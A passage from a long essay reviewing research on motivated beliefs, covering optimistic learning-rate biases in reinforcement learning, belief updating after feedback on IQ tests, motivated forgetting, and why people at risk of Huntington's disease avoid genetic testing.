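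This looks more like confirmation bias than optimism, but it could still be motivated, because people like having chosen well and dislike finding out that the other symbol would have paid.

Chambon and colleagues (2020) compared choices people made freely with choices the task imposed. *Disinformation elicits learning biases*, by Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran, reports that the asymmetry appeared only after free choices. That rules out the simplest biased learning rule, in which the brain gives every good surprise extra weight. The extra weight would have to depend on the person having chosen freely.

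The bias also seems to be related to what people say they believe. Salem-Garcia and colleagues (2023) asked participants how confident they were in their choices. According to Lebreton and Palminteri's summary of the results in *Motivated beliefs may root in biased (reinforcement) learning* (2023), people with more lopsided learning rates were also more overconfident. This is a correlation, so it's possible that confident people stick with their choices and that this makes their learning look lopsided.

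Palminteri and Lebreton (2022) reviewed this research in *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning* and concluded that learning rates generally show the same asymmetry across tasks and species. It appears when people try to win money, avoid losing it or avoid electric shocks, and also in monkeys and rodents. Lebreton and Palminteri suggest that motivated beliefs could therefore come from a hard-wired asymmetry in the brain. Economists had mostly attributed such beliefs to people denying unwelcome facts about themselves and the world, an explanation that presumably doesn't apply to rodents.

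On this hypothesis, reward learning only passes the distortion on. The animal evidence makes an old, shared mechanism more likely, but adult rats have also had a lifetime of rewards, so their bias needn't be inborn. The hypothesis also has to explain why half of Lefebvre's first group showed no clear bias. And it leaves out a large part of the behaviour we started with. A biased learning rule acts on news that has arrived, so it can't explain why Ellen, the biology student, doesn't open the email.

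### Habits that look like optimism

The most serious challenge is that the bias may not exist, or may be much smaller than the fitted learning rates suggest. Suppose someone picks the same symbol ten times in a row through five wins and five losses. She may have learned little from the losses, or she may tend to repeat her last choice whatever the outcome. A model that ignores this habit can only explain her persistence by giving her a low learning rate for losses. Kentaro Katahira made this argument in 2018 and showed that fitting such a model to simulated learners with the habit produces a false bias.

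The obvious remedy is to add habit to the model. Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, used a hybrid model in which each symbol has two running scores. One is the usual expectation of reward. The other rises each time the person chooses the symbol and falls each time she chooses the alternative, regardless of the outcome. The fitting procedure estimates how much each score influences the next choice.

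Sugawara and Katahira ran the task online with 143 people who saw only the outcome of their own choice and 143 who saw both outcomes. Fitting the usual model showed a clear bias in both groups. Adding a tendency to repeat only the most recent choice, as Palminteri and colleagues had done in one of their comparison models, reduced the bias without removing it. When Sugawara and Katahira let this tendency build up over several choices, no significant bias remained. They also reanalysed two earlier datasets in which others had reported a bias, and the bias remained in one of them.

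Even the hybrid model is unreliable. In *Learning asymmetry or perseveration* (2025), Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran used data from ten published experiments by Lefebvre, Palminteri, Chambon, Sugawara and their colleagues. For each participant, they fitted a model with a repetition habit and equal learning rates, and then simulated 1,001 datasets from it. The simulated people had no learning bias, yet when the hybrid model was fitted to their choices, it showed one in nearly every experiment.

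Part of the problem is that the usual fitting method assumes habits are weak, which pulls the estimates of habit towards zero. Lopsided learning rates can then account for some of the repetition that habit should have explained. Dropping the assumption helps, but habit and biased learning produce such similar choices that a short experiment still can't cleanly separate them. In simulations of one common design, the false bias disappeared only after about 7,000 trials, while participants usually do 200 to 400. At seven seconds per trial, the pace of Lefebvre's task, 7,000 trials would take nearly 14 hours.

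Vidal-Perez and colleagues therefore used the simulated datasets as a benchmark for how much bias habit alone would produce. The real bias was larger than this benchmark in five of the ten experiments, or in four when they divided the difference between the learning rates by their sum. Three experiments passed both ways: Lefebvre's first, Palminteri's with both outcomes visible, and one of Chambon's. Neither dataset from Sugawara and Katahira passed. For all ten experiments together, the bias was clearly larger than the benchmark (p < 0.001), with a gap of about 0.1 between the two learning rates.

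So a real but modest asymmetry probably remains. The habit of repeating choices also weakens some of the evidence that doesn't rely on fitted learning rates. Biased participants settled on a favourite between two equally poor symbols, which Lefebvre and colleagues took as a sign of optimism, but people with a repetition habit do that too. Both groups are also slow to switch when the better symbol becomes the worse one.

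The errors caused by these habits don't cancel out across people, even though some people prefer to alternate. In the simulations by Vidal-Perez and colleagues, repeaters produced a strong false bias towards good news, while alternators produced only a weak one in the other direction. Even a group that leaned towards alternating on average could therefore look optimistic. Colas, O'Doherty and Grafton (2024), in *Active reinforcement learning versus action bias and hysteresis*, found that a tendency to alternate was more common than a tendency to repeat, although they measured which button people pressed, in a task where good play involved a lot of switching.

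### Low expectations and slowing learners

People's expectations before their first choice also matter. Lefebvre and colleagues assumed that everyone initially expected an even chance of winning, because participants had already practised with average outcomes. Suppose instead that someone expects to win nothing from either symbol and has a learning rate of 0.3 for all surprises. If her first choice wins, she values that symbol at 0.3 and the other at 0. If it loses, she isn't surprised and still values both at 0.

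Now suppose a researcher assumes the learner started at 0.5. To produce a gap of 0.3 between the symbols after a win, the chosen one must rise from 0.5 to 0.8, which takes a learning rate of 0.6. To produce no gap after a loss, the learning rate must be 0. These estimates make the learner look extremely optimistic, although she was a pessimist who learned equally from wins and losses.

In *The shadowing effect of initial expectation on learning asymmetry*, Ni, Sun and Li (2023) let the model estimate each person's starting expectation. With this change, participants in two experiments (27 and 29 people) seemed to learn faster from bad surprises than from good ones, whether they were playing for gains or trying to avoid losses. The fitted starting expectations were very low. When participants could win or lose 10 points, they apparently began expecting to lose almost every time.

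I̶t's hard to believe that people were really so gloomy about a game they had just practised.

A low starting expectation can look like a habit of repeating choices, because people stick with whichever symbol pays first while the other still looks worthless. The models in these experiments had no term for habit, so the low estimates of starting expectation may partly reflect it. Still, the result shows how much the direction of the bias can depend on an assumption that most researchers treat as a technicality.

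Another problem is that sensible people adjust their estimates less as they learn more. *Bias or Optimality* (Godara, 2025) considers a perfect Bayesian who begins by treating every payout probability as equally likely. After w wins in t trials, she estimates the chance of winning as (w + 1) ÷ (t + 2). This is the same as learning from the next outcome's prediction error at a rate of 1/(t + 3), whether it is a win or a loss. Her first outcome moves her estimate by a third of the prediction error, and her tenth by a twelfth.

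Godara simulated these Bayesian learners and fitted the standard model to their choices. In the fits, they looked biased in the same direction as people. A Bayesian rarely switches symbols once she has seen a lot of evidence, whereas a learner with constant, equal learning rates keeps reacting to the latest outcome. A model whose rates can't fall over time can match the Bayesian's steadiness only by making them unequal.

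When Godara penalized the models for their number of parameters, the Bayesian model fit more of the participants in Palminteri's data best than any other model. Its average advantage over the confirmation model was small, though, and the biased models fit better without the penalty. Godara suggests that many people may combine some bias with a falling learning rate, and doesn't conclude that people are Bayesians.

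In *Learning From Success or Failure*, Harada (2020) reported a similar result for 113 students who chose cards from four decks, two of which offered large gains but lost money overall. The students seemed to learn more from good surprises, even after Harada allowed for repeated choices. The difference disappeared when the learning rates could change with the size of recent surprises, but neither model was best for every student.

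### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The rival explanations differ in what people end up believing. A Bayesian's estimates approach the true probabilities, while a biased learner keeps overvaluing her favourite symbol however long she plays. Godara has therefore proposed, but not run, a test in which people learn about a new symbol at the end of the task and then choose between it and an old one. If the new symbol pays slightly more often than the old favourite, a Bayesian should prefer it and a biased learner should not.

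This has two difficulties. A biased learner would also overvalue the new symbol if she learned about it through her own choices, and someone with a strong habit might pick the old favourite without overvaluing it. Researchers could solve the first problem by teaching people about the new symbol through imposed choices, since Chambon found no bias there. They could solve the second by asking participants how often each symbol had paid and rewarding them for accuracy.

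A reviewer of *Disinformation elicits learning biases* suggested giving people feedback without any choice, so that habit couldn't interfere. Vidal-Perez and colleagues replied that Chambon's experiment had already come close to this, and that the bias disappeared. We would expect this result whether people favour evidence for their own choices or the bias was only a habit of repeating them. A bias that persisted under imposed choices would have been much more informative.

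Choices between a safe symbol and a risky one with the same average payoff could also help distinguish biased learning from habit, because biased learners should come to prefer the risky symbol, while people who repeat choices out of habit should come to prefer the safe one. In simulations, though, the preference for risk appeared only when the bias was stronger than the 0.1 that Vidal-Perez and colleagues estimated from the ten experiments. They have designed a new task that should give clearer evidence, but all ten experiments used older designs.

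### When the bias pays

A learner with unequal learning rates has the wrong expectations but may still earn more. Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz (2022), in *A Normative Account of Confirmation Bias During Reinforcement Learning*, simulated learners who saw the outcomes of both symbols and tried hundreds of combinations of learning rates. Confirmation bias brought no benefit when the learners always chose the symbol they valued more. When their choices were somewhat random, learners with a moderate confirmation bias earned more than those with any pair of equal rates.

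The bias helps because it exaggerates the difference between the symbols. Suppose one pays 65% of the time and the other 35%. With a temperature of 0.3, someone who knows these figures chooses the better symbol 73% of the time. Someone who thinks the figures are 80% and 20% chooses it 88% of the time. Her estimates are wrong, but they rank the symbols correctly, and the larger gap between them makes her less likely to choose the worse symbol through carelessness.

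Godara objects that such comparisons assume an unbiased learner with a constant learning rate, but Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz also tested one whose rate fell over time so that it tracked the true average. When choices had no randomness, this learner did about 0.2% better than the biased one. At three increasing levels of randomness, the biased learner did better by 1.6%, 4.6% and 5.5%. A better objection is that the simulations treat the randomness as fixed. If people could choose more decisively, they could get the same benefit without the false beliefs.

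Too much bias is harmful because a learner can get stuck on the worse symbol. If the symbols pay 75% and 25% of the time and she always picks her favourite, the analysis implies that this can happen once the higher learning rate is more than three times the lower one. In the biased half of Lefebvre's first group, the ratio was nearly seven. Someone with that ratio who started out preferring the worse symbol could come to value it at 69% and the better one at 31%, despite seeing what both paid every time.

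When people see only the outcome of their own choice, the benefit of learning more from good surprises than from bad ones depends on how often the symbols pay. Suppose a learner's rate for good surprises is four times her rate for bad ones. She values symbols that pay 10% and 20% of the time at about 31% and 50%, so the gap between them nearly doubles and the better one is easier to pick. But she values symbols that pay 80% and 90% of the time at about 94% and 97%, which makes them hard to tell apart. She would do better with those symbols if she learned more from bad surprises. In Harada's card game, too, the students with the most optimistic learning rates under the simpler model tended to earn less.

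These benefits complicate the question of whether biased learners deceive themselves. A value of 69% makes the model reproduce a person's choices. She may sincerely expect the symbol to win about two times in three despite the losses she has seen, which would be self-deception if the belief is motivated. Or she may know that the symbol rarely pays and keep pressing it anyway. Salem-Garcia's results on overconfidence suggest that some people do believe the symbol wins that often, but we can't tell from the fitted rates alone.

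The extra money could also explain where the bias comes from. Evolution could favour brains that discount disappointments if this led to better choices over many generations, and a single person could learn to discount them if doing so kept earning more money. To test the second possibility, researchers could have some people practise for weeks with symbols that rarely pay and others with symbols that usually do, then give everyone the same new task. If the bias is learned, the people who practised with the rarely paying symbols should become more optimistic learners than the others. If it's innate and fixed, the kind of practice should make no difference.

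## News about one's own intelligence

Most people would like to be intelligent, but few care which of two symbols pays better, so economists have looked for motivated belief in how people respond to news about their own intelligence. In the usual experiment, participants solve puzzles from an IQ test and state the probability that they scored in the top half of the group. They then receive a signal that is correct a known fraction of the time, and state the probability again. The experimenters know everyone's real score and choose how reliable the signal is, so they can calculate how much each participant should change their estimate.

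### One update, step by step

Suppose Nina thinks she has a 50% chance of being in the top half, and the signal is correct 75% of the time. Of 200 people in her position, 100 are in the top half, and 75 of those get good news. Of the 100 in the bottom half, 25 get good news by mistake. So 75 of the 100 people with good news are in the top half, and Nina should raise her estimate to 75% after good news and lower it to 25% after bad news.

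Good news multiplies Nina's odds by 3 and bad news divides them by 3, because correct signals are three times as common as false ones. Two pieces of good news take her from even odds to 9 to 1, or 90%. One piece of each takes her back to 50%.

To measure asymmetric updating, researchers let good and bad news have different weights, g and b:

odds after good news = old odds × 3^g

odds after bad news = old odds ÷ 3^b

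A perfect Bayesian has weights of 1. Someone with weights below 1 updates too little, and someone whose g is larger than b favours good news. If Nina's weights are 0.8 and 0.5, she goes up to 71% after good news but only down to 37% after bad. If she gets one of each, she ends up at 58%, although the two signals would cancel out for a perfect Bayesian. The weights also avoid the problem in the example of Ellen's two emails, because they equal 1 for anyone who follows Bayes' rule, whatever their starting belief.

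Participants might boast, so many experimenters pay them using a proper scoring rule, under which people maximize their expected reward by stating the probability they believe. *Motivated Mislearning* (Bolte and Fan, 2022) uses a version in which the computer draws a random number between 0 and 100. If the number is higher than the participant's stated probability of being in the top half, it becomes her percentage chance of winning $2. If it's lower, she wins $2 only if she is in the top half.

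Suppose Nina believes 60% but says 80%. This hurts her only if the number falls between 60 and 80, because she then has a 60% chance of winning when she could have had a better one. On average, the exaggeration lowers her chance of winning the $2 prize by 2 percentage points, which costs her 4 cents. An exaggeration of 10 points would cost 1 cent. Payments like these reward accuracy in principle, but even a slightly pleasant belief could be worth more to her than the money.

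### Studies that disagree

Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, gave people feedback about their intelligence and their beauty. People who got good news updated their beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Those who got bad news paid little attention to how strong it was, and their updates were much harder to predict. They were also averse to receiving more information. In a neutral control task, the direction of the news made no difference.

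Mobius, Niederle and colleagues (2011) reported a similar bias in *Managing Self-Confidence*, which tracked the beliefs of 656 undergraduates as they received repeated noisy feedback on an IQ test. The students gave substantially more weight to positive feedback than to negative, and they changed their beliefs too little overall. Both biases were much weaker in a control experiment that had nothing to do with the students' abilities. Many students didn't want to learn more about their ability, and the less confident ones were more reluctant.

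This reluctance resembles Ellen leaving the email unopened, and it fits reinforced thinking. But someone who has just had bad news also has good reason to expect worse, so they might avoid further news even without a learned habit.

Coutts (2018), in *Good news and bad news are still news*, found no such difference between personal and neutral news. Participants updated their beliefs about their own performance, about events that would earn them money, and about events that made no difference to them. In all three cases they gave more weight to bad news than to good, and the order in which the signals arrived affected their updating. Wishful thinking can't easily explain this bias, because it favored bad news and was just as large when participants had no stake in the outcome.

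In *Belief updating*, Barron (2021) tested whether money alone makes news good or bad. The 222 participants, in London and Berlin, judged which of two urns a computer was drawing balls from. One urn held five blue balls and three red, and the other five red and three blue. Barron told participants the starting probability of each urn, which ranged from one in six to five in six, and showed them five draws. For some participants, the mostly blue urn paid £10 and the other 10 pence, so every blue ball was good news. For the rest, both urns paid the same.

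Average updating was close to Bayesian in every group, with no significant difference between good and bad news. Barron also compared people who had the same information but different stakes, or who had seen mirror-image evidence. None of 45 such comparisons was significant, although about two would be expected to be by chance. People with £10 at stake might understate their chances as insurance, since they could then earn something for accuracy if they lost the £10. Barron measured how the payments distorted people's answers about known probabilities and corrected for this, but still found no bias.

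This result is surprising after the symbol experiments, but Barron's participants did not choose the urn, and Chambon's team had found no bias after imposed choices. Barron's participants also knew exactly how informative each ball was, so they were less able to interpret it as they wished.

Other results are just as mixed. Drobner's *The Evolution and Economic Consequences of Overconfidence* (2025) lists nine economics experiments on beliefs about oneself. It classes two as optimistic (Eil and Rao's, and that of Mobius and colleagues), two as pessimistic, and five as showing no asymmetry in the short run. Cavalan, de Gardelle and Vergnaud repeated one of those five in 2023 and again found no biased updating. Barron notes that Eil and Rao found the asymmetry for beauty but not for intelligence, so even their result is weaker evidence of optimism about intelligence than it first appears.

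### What might separate the two sets

One possible explanation is a statistical problem. Suppose people in the top half follow Bayes' rule, giving all news a weight of 1, while people in the bottom half find probability harder and give all news a weight of 0.5. If the signals are 75% reliable and the groups are equal in size, three-quarters of the good news goes to the top half and three-quarters of the bad news to the bottom half. The average weight is then about 0.88 for good news and 0.63 for bad, even though nobody favours good news. Barron's urn experiment avoids this problem because clever people are no more likely than others to draw blue balls.

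This could create false optimism in some studies, but it doesn't explain why others found pessimism. Barron considers several other explanations, including the number of possible outcomes, participants' starting beliefs, how vague those beliefs were, and the size of the stakes. None fully explains the differing results. For example, experiments with similar signals reached different results, and Coutts raised the stakes to as much as $80 without any apparent effect.

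Drobner (2020), in *Motivated Beliefs and Anticipation of Uncertainty Resolution*, proposed that people's optimism depends on whether they expect to learn the truth. A flattering belief brings little benefit if someone is about to contradict it, and it makes the truth more disappointing. Psychologists, who have mostly found optimism, ask about events such as cancer or burglary, where the truth may be decades away. A participant in an IQ experiment may expect to find out her rank before she goes home, and Coutts had told participants outright that they would.

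### Changing what a belief is worth

Comparing intelligence with urns can't show that caring about intelligence causes a bias, because the two differ in other ways. For example, Nina knows the starting probability of an urn exactly but has only a vague impression, built up over years, of how clever she is. A more direct test of belief-based utility would use the same IQ test and the same kind of signal for everyone, record their starting beliefs, and then change how much pleasure they can get from thinking well of themselves.

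Drobner gave 200 people in Munich an IQ test and asked them to state their chances of finishing first, second, third or fourth in a group of four. Half were then told that they would learn their true rank at the end of the session, and the other half were told that they never would. Each person then found out whether they had beaten one randomly chosen member of their group.

People who would never learn their rank shifted their beliefs after good news by 0.67 places for each place that Bayes' rule required, but by only 0.08 after bad news. Among people who would soon learn their rank, the figures were 0.53 after good news and 0.65 after bad news, and the difference wasn't significant.

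These slopes make the bias look larger than it was. People who would never learn the truth did respond to bad news, but by about the same amount whether it was strong or weak. According to Drobner's fitted lines, bad news that should have lowered someone's expected rank by half a place lowered it by about 0.36 places in both groups. The groups differed only when the news was stronger. When Bayes' rule required a drop of a whole place, people who expected to learn the truth lowered their expected rank by 0.68 places and the others by 0.39. On average, those who would never find out ended up only 0.05 places more optimistic than Bayes' rule implied, which wasn't a significant difference.

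Batmanov and Grigoryeva (2023), in *Motivated Beliefs & Anticipation of Uncertainty Resolution*, reproduced these results from the original data but found another weakness. Many participants still thought they might be first after hearing that they had lost to someone, and many thought they might be last after hearing that they had beaten someone. Of the 200 participants, 87 made one of these errors. Without them, the difference between good and bad news was about half as large and no longer significant.

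Excluding these people leaves only 59 in the group that would never learn their rank, too few to detect a moderate bias. It may also remove some of the bias, because a motivated believer might think they could still be first after losing to someone. Batmanov and Grigoryeva's figures weakly support this. Among people who would never learn their rank, 25 of the 50 with bad news made an impossible statement, compared with 16 of the 50 with good news. Among those who would learn it, the number was 23 after either kind of news. The difference in the first group could still be chance, and carelessness must explain many of the impossible statements.

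Drobner and Goerg (2022), in *Motivated Belief Updating and Rationalization of Information*, ran a larger experiment that varied how much people cared about the test. After 419 participants had taken it and estimated their chance of being in the top half, some read an article about how well IQ predicts income and health, and others read one arguing that IQ tests don't really measure intelligence. Everyone then received two signals, each correct two-thirds of the time, and knew they would never learn the truth.

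Participants who had read that IQ tests matter gave good news a weight of 0.80 and bad news a weight of 0.48. In the other group, the weights were 0.64 and 0.62. The table shows what these weights mean for someone who starts at 50% and receives one signal.

| | After good news | After bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect Bayesian | 67% | 33% |
| Read that IQ tests matter | 63% | 42% |
| Read that IQ tests are not valid | 61% | 39% |

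The first group of readers would move up 13 points or down 8, while the second would move 11 points either way. This difference in bias was significant (p = 0.025). After both signals, those who had read that the test matters put their chances 4.8 points higher than the others, adjusting for starting beliefs, scores and gender.

Part of this effect came from people who updated in the wrong direction. According to the fitted model, when readers of the favourable article changed their estimates, they raised them about 13% of the time after bad news and lowered them 4% of the time after good news. For readers of the critical article, the rate of wrong-direction changes was 8% to 9% after either kind of news. When Drobner and Goerg excluded updates in the wrong direction and cases where people didn't update, the difference in bias between the groups was no longer significant (p = 0.163).

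The articles might have changed more than the pleasure of a high score, because someone who has just read that IQ predicts income also has more reason to want an accurate estimate, for example when choosing a career. Drobner and Goerg acknowledge this, but they found no sign of the overall improvement in accuracy that it should have produced.

This is probably the best evidence in this literature that wanting a belief to be true affects how people update it. It also counts against the simplest biased learning rule, because reading one article was enough to change the bias. The experiment doesn't show why people's brains respond to the value of a belief in this way. People may be born with the tendency, or they may have learned from years of school that thinking well of oneself is comforting except shortly before getting grades back.

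### Other ways to soften bad news

People can also accept a bad result and decide that it doesn't matter. At the end of Drobner and Goerg's experiment, participants rated how important the IQ test was for success in studies and at work. Each additional bad signal lowered the odds of a higher rating by about a quarter. Chance partly determined the signals, so the researchers could compare people with equal scores who had received different news. The effect came mainly from the minority whose final beliefs were more pessimistic than Bayes' rule implied. This suggests that some people protect their opinion of themselves and others devalue the test, though Drobner and Goerg hadn't planned this analysis.

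Playing down a test can be reasonable. A student with excellent marks who hears that she did badly on an IQ test has some reason to doubt the test as well as her ability. But that reasoning should not depend on whether she will later find out her rank. In Drobner's earlier experiment, people rated the test as more important after good news only if they would never learn their rank. This fits a motive better than a reasonable inference, although Batmanov and Grigoryeva found that this effect, too, was no longer statistically significant when they excluded people who had made impossible statements.

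People can also doubt the evidence. Bolte and Fan gave participants two reports on whether they were in the top half of an IQ test, and told them there was an even chance that the second report merely repeated the first. With reports that are correct two-thirds of the time and a starting belief of 50%, the probability that the second is a copy rises to 64% if the two agree. Participants generally underestimated this probability, but they were about 4 percentage points more likely to regard two pieces of good news as independent than two pieces of bad news. The difference disappeared when the reports were not about intelligence. Even so, participants' beliefs about their own scores showed no significant asymmetry, so a biased view of the evidence doesn't always lead to a measurably biased conclusion.

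People also explain their results in ways that flatter them, which psychologists call self-serving attribution. In Drobner and Goerg's study, participants who happened to receive more bad signals said they had put less effort into the test, although they received the signals after finishing it. In a 2025 study in *PLOS Computational Biology*, people credited their successes to skill.

Such explanations could produce the unequal learning rates from the symbol experiments. Suppose a player changes her estimate of her skill by 20% of each prediction error, multiplied by the share of the result she attributes to skill. If she attributes 80% of each win and 40% of each loss to skill, her learning rates are 0.16 for wins and 0.08 for losses. She could win half her games and still come to expect to win two-thirds. This might also explain why the bias in Chambon's experiment depended on free choice,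 since people can't take credit for a choice someone else made.

Explaining wins and losses differently isn't always a bias. A strong chess player who loses to a beginner is right to suspect a fluke. To show that wishful thinking is the cause, researchers have to account for what she already had good reason to believe about her skill.

### Bad news that people forget

Most of these experiments end within about an hour, which may be too soon to see some of the bias. In a study published in 2020, Florian Zimmermann gave people feedback on an IQ test and followed their beliefs for longer. According to Drobner's summary, there was no asymmetry at first, but people became more optimistic later. Good feedback had a lasting effect on their beliefs, while the effect of bad feedback faded, and they also remembered the bad feedback less well. Sharot, Korn and Dolan had found no such difference in memory,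 but they tested people soon after the news.

Jeanne Hagenbach, Nicolas Jacquemet and Philipp Sternal studied a subtler kind of forgetting in *The motivated memory of noise* (2025). They reminded all participants whether their feedback was good or bad, but reminded only some of them how reliable it was. Without the second reminder, people with bad feedback remembered it as less reliable than it had been and kept a better opinion of themselves. If Nina remembers that a signal put her in the bottom half but thinks it was correct 60% of the time instead of 75%, she can apply Bayes' rule perfectly and still put her chance of being in the top half at 40% instead of 25%.

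When people in Zimmermann's experiment could earn more for accuracy, they recalled the bad feedback and much of the bias disappeared. Money offered at the time of recall can't restore a lost memory, so at least some of these people must still have had the information. Some may have guessed that the feedback was bad, reasoning that they would have remembered praise.

They may have believed the bad news all along and given a flattering answer until honesty paid better, in which case they weren't deceiving themselves. Or they may have sincerely judged their ability by whatever came to mind, without recalling the bad feedback until they had a reason to search for it. That would be self-deception in the sense used here, because the evidence against their belief was still in their memory. It would also resemble von Hippel and Trivers's suggestion that accurate information can persist outside awareness.

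Reinforced thinking could explain the second possibility. Recalling a bad result is unpleasant, so people may learn to stop searching their memory before they reach it, and a payment makes the search worthwhile again. But the payment would have the same effect if people were born with a tendency to avoid painful memories. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by rewarding some people over several weeks for recalling their failures accurately, then giving everyone new feedback on a different test. If reward shapes what people recall, the trained group should forget less of the new bad news than the others, even without being paid to remember it.

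## People at risk of Huntington's disease who avoid the test

Participants in the IQ experiments who overrated their intelligence usually lost very little money as a result. People at risk of Huntington's disease can make much more serious mistakes by believing that they are healthy. A blood test would show whether they carry the mutation that causes the disease, but most never take it.

Huntington's disease is an inherited brain disorder that causes involuntary movements, psychiatric problems and a gradual loss of mental ability. It usually starts between the ages of 30 and 50, and people die about 20 years later. Each child of a carrier has a 50% chance of inheriting the faulty gene, and everyone who inherits it eventually develops the disease. A predictive test, available since 1993, shows with certainty whether someone is a carrier.

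According to *Huntington's disease*, a 2024 clinical primer, fewer than 20% of symptom-free people at risk ask for the test, mainly because no treatment slows the disease. That may change, since US regulators aim to decide on a gene therapy called AMT-130 by May 1, 2027 (HDBuzz, *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD*). Even without a treatment, carriers could use the result to decide when to retire, how much to save and whether to have children.

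### What untested people believe and do

Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, used data on 1,001 people in the United States and Canada who were at risk and hadn't taken the test when they enrolled. The participants answered questions about their lives and their risk roughly every nine months for up to ten years. At each visit an investigator also examined them for signs of the disease, such as involuntary movements or an unsteady walk, but didn't tell them the results.

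Only about 7% took the test during those ten years, and about 5% took it before showing any signs. The laboratory charged $200 to $300, and the consultations that most centres require might double the bill. But only 20% of participants called cost an important reason for not testing, while 60% said the same of a preference for living with uncertainty. Other common reasons, according to *Non‐Directiveness and Authenticity in the Predictive Genetic Clinic*, are fear of a bad result and worry about what it would mean for one's children.

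Participants with few signs of Huntington's disease put their chance of carrying the gene at about 40% on average. Those with unmistakable signs, whose actual risk was over 99%, put it at 52%, and 11% of them said there was no chance they carried it. For every 10-percentage-point increase in actual risk, the stated risk rose by less than one point.

The 40% figure isn't clearly optimistic. The risk starts at 50% but falls as people get older without becoming ill. By Oster and colleagues' own figures, it is about 37% for someone who reaches their early forties without symptoms, and the participants' average age was 42. So the evidence for wishful thinking comes almost entirely from people who already had signs of the disease.

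Some of those people may not have noticed the signs. Oster and colleagues adjusted for this by looking at how often known carriers notice symptoms of the same severity, but known carriers are presumably watching for them. Klinowski and Paulsen (2013), in *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*, raise the more basic problem that the disease can damage the parts of the brain needed to recognize one's own impairments. A patient might then sincerely deny being ill for reasons unrelated to what they want to believe. Oster and colleagues had considered whether participants were confused, and replied that stated risk barely rose even among people with mild signs. This is a good answer to the worry about confusion, but a weaker one to Klinowski and Paulsen, since people might lose some awareness of their symptoms before they have trouble answering questions.

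The participants' plans looked optimistic too. People who were sure they carried the gene were more likely than those sure they didn't to retire, divorce, become pregnant, or make big changes to their finances or recreation. The difference averaged about 10 percentage points a year across these five behaviours. Untested people with the most severe signs, whose risk was over 90%, differed from known non-carriers by only 2 points. Allowing for sampling error, the true difference is probably still below 7 points, but it would have been about 9 if they had acted in proportion to their risk. They did retire somewhat more often than non-carriers, so they may not have ignored their symptoms completely.

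### How economists came to count feelings about the future

People enjoy looking forward to a holiday and dread an operation. Bentham and Hume wrote about such pleasures and pains, but later, standard economic theory assumed, a little oddly, that a belief matters only because of the decisions it leads to. Theories of belief-based utility take these feelings into account again.

In an early model from 1982, George Akerlof and William Dickens described workers in dangerous jobs who persuade themselves that the job is safe because fear is unpleasant. These workers may then not use safety equipment. Andrew Caplin and John Leahy developed a general theory of anticipatory feelings in 2001. In their theory, people can be anxious about the future while judging its probabilities correctly, so dread alone doesn't imply a false belief.

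Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole studied a different benefit. Someone who tends to give up too easily may do better if she overrates her ability, because confidence keeps her working. Their 2016 review of motivated beliefs covers both the comfort a belief brings and the help it gives in pursuing a goal. In 2018, George Loewenstein and Andras Molnar described belief-based utility as having a renaissance in economics.

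Oster and colleagues used a model from *Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005). In this model, a person's happiness depends partly on the future she expects, so optimism makes her happier now. But she also acts on her beliefs, so optimism leads her to make worse decisions. She can't enjoy the thought of being rich next year while saving as if she will be poor. Brunnermeier and Parker assume that she holds whichever beliefs give her the highest average happiness over her life, after accounting for the worse decisions they cause.

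One of their examples is a worker who overestimates her future income and spends too much while she is young. Each year she earns less than she expected, but she thinks she was unlucky and remains optimistic about the years ahead.

### The best amount of optimism

A simplified version of the model needs only one line. Let p be the true chance of a good outcome and q the chance that a person believes in:

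net benefit = a(q − p) − c(q − p)²

The first term is the pleasure of anticipation, and a is the amount of pleasure per unit of optimism. The second term is the harm from worse decisions, and c measures how expensive mistakes are. The net benefit is highest where a little more optimism would add as much harm as pleasure, which happens when

q − p = a ÷ (2c)

With a = 0.1 and c = 0.5, the best distortion is 0.10, so someone with a 50% chance of being free of the Huntington's gene should believe that her chance is 60%. If mistakes do five times as much harm, so that c = 2.5, the best distortion falls to 0.02, and she should believe 52%.

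| Distortion (q − p) | Pleasure | Harm when c = 0.5 | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0020 | 0.0002 | 0.0018 |
| 0.05 | 0.0050 | 0.0013 | 0.0038 |
| 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| 0.20 | 0.0200 | 0.0200 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.0300 | 0.0450 | −0.0150 |

In this formula, some optimism is always better than none, however harmful mistakes are. Halving the distortion halves the pleasure but cuts the harm to a quarter, so as the distortion shrinks, the harm becomes negligible compared with the pleasure. The harm grows with the square of the distortion because small departures from the best decision usually matter very little. A person who should save $10,000 a year loses almost nothing by saving $9,900, because enjoying the extra $100 now nearly makes up for having less later. If she saves only $5,000, the missing dollars would have been much more useful to her in old age than they are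 today.

This argument depends on decisions being able to change gradually. When people have only two options, a small distortion may do no harm until it makes them choose the wrong one, and then all the harm comes at once.

### Why someone might refuse the test

Oster and colleagues added a test to the model. Suppose Ruth has a 50% chance of carrying the gene. With the right plans, a healthy life is worth 1 to her and a life with the disease is worth 0. The wrong plans reduce either value by 0.9. Looking forward to a life is worth 0.8 times as much to her as living it.

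If Ruth doesn't take the test, she can believe she is healthy, which gives her 0.8 in anticipation. Later she has a 50% chance of being healthy, worth 1, and a 50% chance of being ill with the wrong plans, worth −0.9. Her average total is 0.8 + 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.85. If she takes the test, she has a 50% chance of good news, worth 0.8 + 1 = 1.8, and a 50% chance of bad news, worth 0, so her average total is 0.9.

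The test is therefore worth only 0.05 to Ruth, and a little expense or inconvenience could put her off. If anticipation didn't matter to her, the test would be worth 0.45. If she gave anticipation slightly more weight, anything above 0.9, she would refuse even a free test.

The test becomes more valuable to Ruth as her risk rises, because planning for a healthy life is more likely to be a mistake. At a 90% risk it is worth 0.09. This fits the data, since participants with the clearest signs were the most likely to get tested, though most of them still didn't.

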